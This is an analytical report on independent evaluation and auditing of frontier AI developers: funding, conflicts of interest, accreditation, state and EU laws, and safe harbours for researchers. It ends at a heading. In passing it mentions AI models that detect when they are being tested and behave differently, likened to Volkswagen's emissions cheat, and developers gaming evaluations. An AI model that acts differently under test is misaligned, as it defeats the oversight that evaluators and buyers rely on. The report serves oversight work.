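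Attempts to break a model's safeguards are harder to re-check. Two competent teams may find different weaknesses, so the first team was not necessarily careless if it missed a fault that the second found. A verdict that a company has a poor safety culture is harder still to re-check, because there is no measurement like the pollution reading that a second evaluator could repeat.

Planted faults could sometimes replace a re-check. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which whoever employs a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could give evaluators a model in which it had hidden faults. If a competent team had an independent 80% chance of catching each of five faults, it would miss all five only about once in 3,000 attempts. Planted faults are better at testing whether an evaluator is diligent and competent than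 whether it would publish an embarrassing result about a real client.

The reductions in pollution also depended on a regulator that could close a plant. An honest report on an AI developer may have less effect if no authority has to act on it, unless buyers act on it themselves.

### Contracts, timing and AEF-1

AI developers have more control over their evaluators than the plants in Gujarat had over their auditors. As of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, developers and evaluators almost always negotiate their contracts privately and case by case. The public rarely sees the terms, and developers sometimes do not name the evaluator. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing.

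A developer can influence an assessment without editing its conclusions. Evaluators often get only days and rarely more than a few weeks, and a model update during that time can invalidate earlier results. Developers also often refuse to promise not to train on the evaluator's questions, and such training could make the test unreliable for future models. The Frontier Model Forum recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", and in a voluntary system the developer decides when they are appropriate.

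What an evaluation covers matters as much as who conducts it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Developers may also decide who sees the results. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes an earlier arrangement with the American government's testing institute. Scale, a private company, ran the tests, and developers chose whether to share their results with the institute, so they could withhold bad ones.

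Evaluators also keep secrets, sometimes for good reasons. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) places information about non-public models in its most restricted category, including when METR is testing them and for which developer. Only the researchers directly involved have this information, and they use codenames. The rule protects commercial secrets, but it also prevents outsiders from counting the assessments that begin and never lead to a publication.

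The AI Evaluator Forum tried to set a minimum for such arrangements with AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the standard's release at the forum's public launch in December 2025. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, it also requires that payment not depend on results. The forum recommends that evaluators and developers write its standards into their contracts.

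AEF-1 deals well with contingent fees, which are simple to ban. Disclosing that an evaluator depends on a developer for repeat business and access helps a reader decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't change the evaluator's incentives. Staff of METR and Transluce helped to write the standard, so evaluators were partly setting their own rules. The hospital can still use the standard when a supplier shows it a favourable report, by asking what share of the evaluator's income came from the developer and who had the right to stop publication.

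A limit on the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one client would be hard to meet. An evaluator with four equal clients gets 25% of its income from each, and it would need at least seven equal clients to bring every share below 15%. There are few frontier developers, and not all of them hire outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit than finance, or evaluators that also do other kinds of work.

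### Who pays the main evaluators in 2026

Philanthropy and payments from developers support most AI evaluators, according to Brundage and colleagues, but individual groups differ a great deal.

| Evaluator | Who pays | What it needs from developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, including foundations and UK AISI; a small part from a contract with the European AI Office | Access and free tokens |
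| Apollo Research | Generally whoever commissions the work, at market rates | Contracts and access |
| Epoch AI | Developers for some projects, including OpenAI and xAI | Access to closed models |
| Arena | Developers, among others, who buy its evaluations | Models to rank, and customers |
| UK AISI | The British government, about £66 million a year | Access to unreleased models |
| The American institute | The American government, $10 million a year | Voluntary testing agreements |

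METR and Apollo Research disagree about whether evaluators should take developers' money. METR believes independent funding helps keep its research accurate. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in established industries, at least until better mechanisms exist. Apollo Research refuses fees that depend on the outcome, takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes staff from any evaluation in which they have a financial interest.

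METR's policy better protects the evaluator against the loss of a client. Apollo Research's policy would be easier to extend to many more evaluators, because funding grows with demand for evaluations and does not depend on finding more donors. Under both policies, the developer still decides whether to give the evaluator access.

### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. They did not recommend a particular one, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

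Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled industry fund. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate those who worked with a single company. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation achieves little if the company also chooses the next auditor.

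Developers that contribute to a shared fund for evaluation would have some reason to want accurate evaluations of one another, because a disaster at one company can damage the whole industry. After the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, distrust spread to other producers. But the contributors would all prefer standards they already meet, and would not welcome evidence that the technology as a whole is more dangerous than they had claimed. If contributions are voluntary, a developer can also threaten to stop paying.

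A compulsory levy removes that threat. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for many more audits. The body that spends the money has a reason to learn the truth if the public will blame it for a failure it should have caught. But it may be slow to admit it was wrong to approve a developer, and developers would lobby over its appointments and the levy rate. The Gujarat experiment did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves.

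Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a direct interest in accurate evaluations. In an early example, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865. The association grew into the first of the TÜV inspection organisations.

An insurer has no financial reason to care about harm beyond the limit of its policy. If it covers up to £10 million of a hospital's losses, it loses the same amount whether an accident causes £20 million of harm or £2 billion. It may also prefer to raise the premium or exclude AI instead of paying for a better evaluation, and some insurers already exclude harm from AI. One fault in a popular model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once, which makes AI harder to insure than cars. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think insurance would also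 need strong liability laws, so that developers have losses to insure against.

Customers want to know whether a product will work for them, and the hospital wants an accurate count of wrong doses. But hospitals would rather someone else paid for the evaluation. If it costs £300,000 and is worth £10,000 to each of 100 hospitals, it is worth £1 million in total, but no hospital will buy it alone. At least thirty would have to share the cost and decide whether the others could read the report.

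Evaluations that customers pay for would also focus on harm to customers. A hospital gains little from learning whether its model could help a stranger attack a power grid. And after the hospital has spent a year connecting a model to its records, the manager who chose the model may be reluctant to commission an evaluation that might find problems with it.

Public money can pay for tests that benefit everyone, including people who never buy a model. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme of standardised evaluations on blind data, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a federal agency and does not depend on developers' fees. Officials also have an interest in finding dangers that voters would blame them for.

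A government may also want its own country's developers to win, or may keep findings secret because they are useful for defence. Its priorities can change with an election. Brundage and colleagues add that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that leaving most audits to private groups avoids giving one institution too much power over AI.

Donors can fund work that no customer or insurer would buy, such as METR's research on whether developers could lose control of their models. Donors who worry about such risks want warnings early enough to act on. They also give according to their beliefs, so they may spend more on studying an unlikely catastrophe than a common error in discharge letters. An evaluator that depends on worried donors has some reason not to reassure them. Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

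A mixture of payers would make an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, but it would not give the evaluator access to a developer's models. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that called for more funding for evaluation research, noted that outside evaluators already faced significant limits on access. A developer with no duty to grant access could refuse even a highly qualified team with long-term funding.

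## Who is allowed to evaluate: qualifications, accreditation and the law

Six companies that develop AI models have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They can choose almost anyone, because an AI auditor does not have to pass an exam or hold a licence. By contrast, a firm must register with a public regulator before it can audit the accounts of a listed American company.

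### Matching the evaluator to the question

An evaluator's suitability depends on its competence, independence, access and accountability. Accountability here means what the evaluator stands to lose if it gets a result wrong or hides one. None of the usual candidates does well on all four.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Access | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Strong on weapons and cyberattacks, where some knowledge is secret | No fees from developers, but exposed to politics | Mostly by voluntary agreement | To ministers and legislators, though findings often stay secret |
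| Specialist non-profits | Strong on dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour | Varies with funding, and all need developers' goodwill | The deepest at present | To their boards and donors |
| Accounting and security firms | Strong on records and internal controls, weaker on model behaviour | Clients pay them | By contract | To professional bodies, clients and courts |
| Academics | Broad, including medicine and law | Usually high, unless a developer funds the work | Mostly public models | To their universities and other researchers |
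| Industry bodies | Can borrow the developers' own experts | Low, since their members make the models | Potentially deep | To their members |

The best evaluator therefore depends on the question. Clinicians at a university can judge whether a model makes up drug doses, because they know the right dose and need only the public version of the model. An accounting firm can check whether the developer followed its own release procedure. A government institute is suited to running tests about biological weapons, because a realistic test contains information that nobody should publish.

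One organisation can also write a test and another can run it. A developer's staff can often write good tests of a new model with little effort, because they know it well and have full access, but they want it to score well. An outsider can reduce this bias by choosing among the developer's tests, adding some of its own and judging the answers.

Examining a whole company takes two sets of skills that few organisations combine. Technical evaluators understand model behaviour and methods of attack, while assurance professionals know how to examine internal controls and weigh evidence. Desai thinks an assessment needs both, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, expects a severe shortage of organisations with both sets of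 skills at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

Outsiders who help with a developer's testing face the same conflict of interest as those who advise it. The Frontier Model Forum describes outsiders who design a special assessment for a developer or provide extra staff during busy periods. A firm that does either should not later audit that testing.

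### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the fullest account of the two-page text and describes four layers of control.

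First, each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should check them again. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

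The external auditor therefore judges the company's controls, including those on cyber, biological and chemical risks. A favourable report would give the hospital little information about how well a model writes discharge letters. Desai adds that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

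The commitments had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on them with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

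The companies may therefore hire their auditors a month before they have written the standards that the auditors will check. The audits have no deadline. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force also has no statutory authority, so it cannot penalise a company that misses a date.

A company could meet the December deadline in very different ways. Anthropic might name METR, whose staff already work in its offices, although METR takes no fee, so "hire" would be a loose description. Another company might pay a consultancy to spend two weeks reading its policies. Both companies could say they were externally audited, but the hospital could compare the audits only if the companies chose to publish enough about them.

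### The first audit mandate

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. From January 2028, the largest frontier developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in specialists, even if none of its partners had ever tested a model. The developer chooses the auditor, and the audit section does not require official approval.

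Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, and an ordinary audit fee cannot, since the Act allows one. It is less clear whether a large consulting contract counts. The section sets no limit on how many years a developer may keep the same auditor.

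The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions protect real secrets, but they also make it harder for an auditor to defend a finding that the developer later disputes, because the evidence stays with the developer.

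The audit mainly concerns a document that the developer writes itself. Each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, such as cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but the developer sets its own thresholds for when a model could be dangerous. A company that followed a lax plan perfectly would get a better audit report than one that broke a cautious plan twice.

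The auditor could do all this without testing a model. The audit covers compliance with "this Section", and the duty to report incidents is in a different section, so incident reporting also seems to fall outside the audit. Latham & Watkins read the scope more broadly, as compliance with the Act's requirements in general.

The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. An invented dose in a letter falls far outside this definition, so the hospital cannot treat an Illinois audit as evidence of medical accuracy.

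The audit report must list everyone who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the methods and information they used. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it must explain what kind of information it removed and why.

State officials also receive the redacted copy. The Act does not clearly entitle them to an unredacted one, although its drafters apparently expected some to reach them, since it exempts unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. A first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million, and a later one as much as $3 million.

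### Laws that stop short of an audit

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resemble the Illinois law in most other respects. Both require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but Latham & Watkins calls this a self-described policy commitment, not an audit mandate. A developer that seldom uses outsiders could presumably comply by saying so.

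An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to let the federal government examine advanced models for a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The reviews are voluntary, and their rules were initially secret. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported in August that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing. Companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join a review without knowing its terms. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Trump to publish the framework.

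Congress could replace this arrangement with a law. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) is a discussion draft from June, so neither is binding. A federal law could also take the place of the Illinois law, because Illinois will let developers comply with federal rules instead of its own if those rules require equivalent audits and incident reports. The White House accord would not meet that condition because it imposes no requirements.

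The European Union comes closer to requiring an outside evaluation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but the evaluator doesn't have to be independent. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that can include source code. Developers can sign the Act's voluntary Code of Practice as a way of showing compliance. Koivula and Tlaie note that the Code specifies when a developer needs an independent assessment.

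Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and adequate information security. A developer that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, but must take the extra uncertainty into account. This exception is sensible when qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help increase the supply. The European think tank interface has urged the EU and its member states to do so through grants and competitions.

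The evaluators' findings go to the EU's AI Office with the developer's own report on the model, but the public may see only a summary. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025 but signed the White House accord a year later.

| Rule | Outside assessment required? | Who qualifies | What the assessor can see | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Promised, but not by law | Undefined | Whatever the company agrees to | A committee of the company's board |
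| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The state and the public, with redactions |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | The public can read the developer's policy on using third parties |
| EU Code of Practice | Usually, for signatories | Outsiders with relevant expertise and good security | The model, with enough access for the test | The AI Office, with a summary for the public in some cases |

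### What happened to New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which predates all of these rules, requires audits of software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results.

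The audit is mainly a simple calculation. The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If a tool selects 100 of 400 men (25%) and 60 of 300 women (20%), the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

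New York City's law on automated hiring and promotion tools defines independence fairly strictly. Auditors cannot have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and they cannot have a direct financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. But the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives equal weight to the score and an interview can conclude that the law does not apply.

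For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about automated hiring tools. An employer with no report may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the legal definition. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the paper's title refers to this problem.

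Enforcement did not resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied heavily on complaints, but rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved.

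These failures had little to do with the auditors' qualifications. Employers could decide that they were exempt, and the agency rarely found out if they were wrong. Illinois avoids the first problem by using measures of size that a developer cannot easily dispute. Its penalties are also much larger than New York City's, which start at no more than $500. But as under the city's hiring law, an auditor can complete the required procedure without establishing whether the product is good enough to use.

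### Accreditation and registers

Accreditation is formal recognition by an outside body that an evaluator is competent and independent. The accreditor examines the certifier, which in turn examines the developer. Anthropic, for example, has a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Desai's firm, Schellman, issued it under accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board. The certificate concerns how Anthropic manages risks and responsibilities, and does not include an error rate for Claude.

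Desai, whose firm has a commercial interest in accreditation, favours it where appropriate as one way to verify evaluators' competence and impartiality. The argument does not depend on that interest, because one competent body could check each evaluator for hundreds of hospitals that lack the skill to do so.

Accreditors need a settled method to check evaluators against. An accreditor can send a laboratory a water sample with a known amount of lead and see whether it reports the right figure. AI evaluation has few comparable checks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remain very hard to build, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. An accreditor could still check an evaluator's security, record-keeping and conflicts of interest. If it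 also prescribed the tests, evaluators might keep using them long after models had learned to recognise them.

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the main challenges for the AI assurance market. Accreditation addresses quality most directly, but it cannot make a developer share information with an accredited evaluator.

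California is starting with a voluntary register of "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models and systems. SB 813, one of two bills on the subject that the governor signed on 9 September 2026, sets up the scheme and takes effect in January 2027. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, says it will create requirements to ensure these organisations have appropriate expertise. The state's Government Operations Agency will run the scheme and convene working groups to develop the standards.

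The other bill, AB 1405, is stricter. It creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that only auditors on the register may offer or conduct an AI audit. Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord have their headquarters in California, so the register could settle a question the accord left open.

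Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislature has told a commission to recommend a law for licensing AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects a bill in early 2027. If each state writes its own rules, an evaluator may have to qualify separately in several states to audit one developer.

### Inspecting the auditors

An accreditor mostly checks whether an evaluator is able to do good work, while a public inspectorate can reopen a finished audit and check whether the work was good. American financial auditors have had such an inspectorate, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), since the Enron scandal, and some people want an equivalent for AI.

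The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers every firm that audits companies listed in the United States. Its staff inspect the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. They select individual audits, read the working papers and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The board can fine firms and ban individuals. A compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members.

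PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. A deficiency means the auditor lacked sufficient evidence, not necessarily that the accounts were wrong. The inspectors also tend to pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, registered firms with qualified staff carried out these audits, following detailed standards, more than twenty years after Enron. The first AI audits are unlikely to be better.

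Audit firms can also try to game the inspections. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest, paid a $50 million penalty in a case that included the theft of inspection plans. People it had recruited from the PCAOB helped it learn in advance which of its audits the board would examine. An AI inspectorate would be at similar risk, since its staff would have rare skills and both evaluators and developers would want to hire them.

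There are so few frontier developers that an inspectorate could reopen every audit, rather than a sample, if the six signatories of the accord each have one audit a year. Sampling can miss bad audits. Suppose an auditor does 20 audits a year, of which five are bad, and inspectors reopen two at random. They have a 45% chance of finding at least one bad audit in a year, and an 83% chance over three years.

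A body that inspected AI auditors, as the PCAOB inspects financial auditors, would need to see the evidence behind their audits. Financial auditors keep working papers, but an AI auditor in Illinois may have to leave its notes with the developer, and the model it tested may no longer exist in the same form. A law creating such a body would have to make developers preserve the tested version and the records, and give inspectors the right to see them. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020 and knows the financial system well, but none of the accord's four layers checks the external auditor.

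### One gatekeeper for the industry

Another approach, which the Center for Democracy and Technology lists among recent proposals, is to have a single independent or semi-independent body do the testing. The idea of a common body also has support within the industry. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026.

FINRA, which regulates American brokers, is a precedent for having developers fund such a body. It gets its money largely from fees and fines on the firms it oversees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Industry funding could pay for salaries that a government institute cannot match. Common tests would also let the hospital compare models directly, and a developer that failed could not switch to a more lenient examiner.

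The objections concern who controls the body and what happens when it is wrong. Members that pay for it will want a say over its budget, leaders and tests, and they would prefer standards they already meet. Government supervision reduces this danger only if the supervisor understands the technology well enough to disagree.

A single examiner's mistakes also affect every buyer. In the audit example used earlier, a model that passes has an 82% chance of being good. If a model must pass two such examiners who make independent mistakes, the share of poor models that get through falls from 20% to 4%, and the chance that a passing model is good rises to 95%. However, the share of good models that fail also rises, from 10% to 19%. Adding examiners makes a certificate more reliable if the developer needs them all to agree, but less reliable if it can pick the most favourable one.

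An evaluator with the power to block a release could do more harm than one that only publishes results, because outsiders cannot test a model that never reaches the market. When a published score is mistaken, another evaluator can challenge it with its own score. An industry body could start by publishing common tests and every member's results, and leave decisions about release to public authorities.

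### Researchers nobody invited

Official tests can miss what an outsider finds by testing in a different way. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from diesel cars they had driven on ordinary roads with portable equipment. A Volkswagen that had passed its official laboratory test emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The company later admitted that software in its cars detected the laboratory test and fully cleaned the exhaust only then. Accredited evaluators face the same problem with AI models that detect when they are being tested.

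Many developers' terms forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, so researchers who test those safeguards uninvited can lose their accounts halfway through a study. A company might also sue them under computer misuse laws. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety researchers from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that much of their difficulty came from companies' terms and account suspensions, which an exemption would not change.

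A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects researchers who act in good faith. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two kinds in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A legal safe harbour stops a company from suing over research that follows agreed rules on disclosing faults. A technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account from suspension, for example by letting an independent body such as a university decide who is a genuine researcher. Without this protection, a company could promise not to sue and still end the research by suspending the account.

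The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. Signatories must also not retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the models and publishing what they find. This protection has conditions, and it does not cover anyone who deliberately disrupts the service. A sensible safe harbour would also exclude anyone who looks at other customers' data or publishes a working attack before the developer has had time to respond.

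Restricting tests to accredited firms could mean that many more faults are missed, even if those firms are much better than everyone else at finding them. Suppose five firms each have a 30% chance of finding a certain fault. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 83%. Adding 200 independent outsiders with a 1% chance each raises that to about 98%. In practice, accredited firms that follow the same standard will tend to miss the same faults, which makes people with other methods even more valuable.

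The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) explains that checks against a defined standard can trigger repairs or decide whether a product may enter a market, while detailed, open-ended investigations of particular harms can show where established approaches fall short. A regulator needs a qualified and accountable person to sign the results of the standard checks, but it has no similar reason to stop a doctor, a student or a journalist from investigating harms.

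California's ban on unregistered auditors could apply to anyone who publishes a test of a model if officials read "AI audit" broadly. A narrower rule would let only registered firms call themselves auditors or issue reports that satisfy a legal requirement. A hospital could then test a model on its own letters and warn other hospitals about invented doses without registering as an auditor.

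## Whether large in-house teams give developers an advantage in oversight

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that most expertise in frontier AI safety sits inside the companies that build the models. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would license outside organisations to check developers' safety plans. A common complaint is that in-house expertise gives the largest developers an unfair advantage in oversight.

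The complaint combines four claims: large developers can prepare for audits better than small ones, they shape the standards and tests, regulators defer to their self-assessments, and governments may ask them to judge their rivals.

### Preparing for an audit

A developer with a large testing team can run an auditor's likely tests months in advance, fix the faults it finds and hand over its records in good order. Audits are meant to encourage most of this preparation. Brundage and colleagues expect developers that anticipate an outside review to strengthen their safeguards earlier, and a hospital that buys the model is better off if the faults are fixed before the audit. But a small developer with an equally good model and untidy records may get a worse report, and the audit will probably cost it more in proportion to its size.

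A company's preparation for an audit becomes a problem when the auditor lacks the resources to look beyond it. Brundage and colleagues write that outside evaluators generally have a fraction of the computing budget, staff and specialised tools that developers' own teams have. They give no figures, but a later arrangement suggests the scale: Apollo Research is sending six people into OpenAI for four months, which is about two years of work for one person.

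Computing power matters most for rare faults. If an attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can afford 3,000 attempts has a 26% chance of seeing it succeed. A developer that makes 100,000 attempts will almost certainly see it. More money alone would not close this gap, because developers also limit how fast outsiders can send requests. At ten requests a minute, 100,000 attempts take a week, which may be all the time the evaluator has. Evaluators also lose some of that time to software faults that appear only after hours of testing.

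Outsiders may also lack the right mix of people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, because they mainly need access to people. That favours evaluators who work inside the company. In earlier pilots, some developers shared only fixed examples of a model's written reasoning, which left evaluators unable to examine the reasoning behind each answer.

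### When the developer can see the questions

When an evaluator tests a closed model, the developer can record the questions and add them, with correct answers, to the training data for its next model. Suppose a model answers 60% of a certain kind of question correctly. Its successor is no more capable but has trained on the evaluator's 500 questions, so it might get 90% of those right and still only 60% of new ones. An evaluator who reused the old questions would report a large improvement that customers would not notice.

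The evaluator can detect this by holding back half the questions and comparing scores on the two halves, provided they are equally hard. But sending the second half exposes it too, so the evaluator has to keep writing new questions. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise to keep no record of what they send. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) notes that it is unclear whether evaluators get this option or could check that the developer honours it. When the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3, they used a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private one away from the company's servers.

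A developer could also cheat without any training, by giving the evaluator a more careful version of the model than customers get. Volkswagen's cars needed software to detect an emissions test, but an AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

Developers have secrets to protect as well, such as the model's weights and training methods. Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict using sets. Let P be the information one side wants to keep private and R the information it needs from the other, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when

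P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M

both contain something, meaning that each side needs something the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need the model's internals, for example, while the developer wants to watch the evaluator's activity to make sure it stays within the agreed limits. Watching that activity can reveal the questions.

One solution is a neutral intermediary that sees both the model and the test and tells each side only what that side needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

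Another option is a secure enclave, a sealed area of a chip that even the computer's owner cannot read. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the questions, and only the agreed results come out. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, though only on small systems not in commercial use. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration that could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

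Cryptography might eventually do the same job. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, can already support some audits of private models. But existing proposals assume the model's owner can see the whole audit. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that would let a developer prove it was not recording an evaluator's questions.

Some developers argue that they should see more of how their models are tested. After METR, then called ARC, examined one of Anthropic's models, the company said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more access and information. Evaluators might then waste time rediscovering what the company already knew, but they would keep their independence.

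A developer of any size that runs its own closed model can see the questions evaluators send to it. A large developer can make more use of them because it has the staff to write thousands of similar questions. Developers of downloadable models can't see the questions when evaluators run the models on their own computers.

### Who writes the standards

In the European Union, many details of the AI Act depend on technical standards. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing the main standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society.

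Writing standards takes years of meetings, and standards bodies usually don't pay participants. A large company can spare engineers for this more easily than a hospital can spare a doctor. But a count of members doesn't show whose arguments prevailed, and the corporate members include small firms and consultants whose interests differ from those of the largest developers. The committee also works mainly on high-risk uses, such as medical devices, rather than frontier models. Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, though developers took part in the consultations.

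Developers influence audits more directly by writing the promises that auditors check. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies' safety plans often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about safeguards. An auditor can check a claim that safeguards stop 99% of attacks in a named test, but has nothing definite to check if the developer only says they are "robust". The Illinois law still lets developers write their own plans.

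Excluding developers entirely from test design would waste their staff's knowledge. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue for a bigger role for public bodies where companies have weak incentives to prevent a serious harm, or where a test needs classified information. When a danger is urgent and no test exists, they would let whoever can develop one fastest do so.

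### What failed at Boeing

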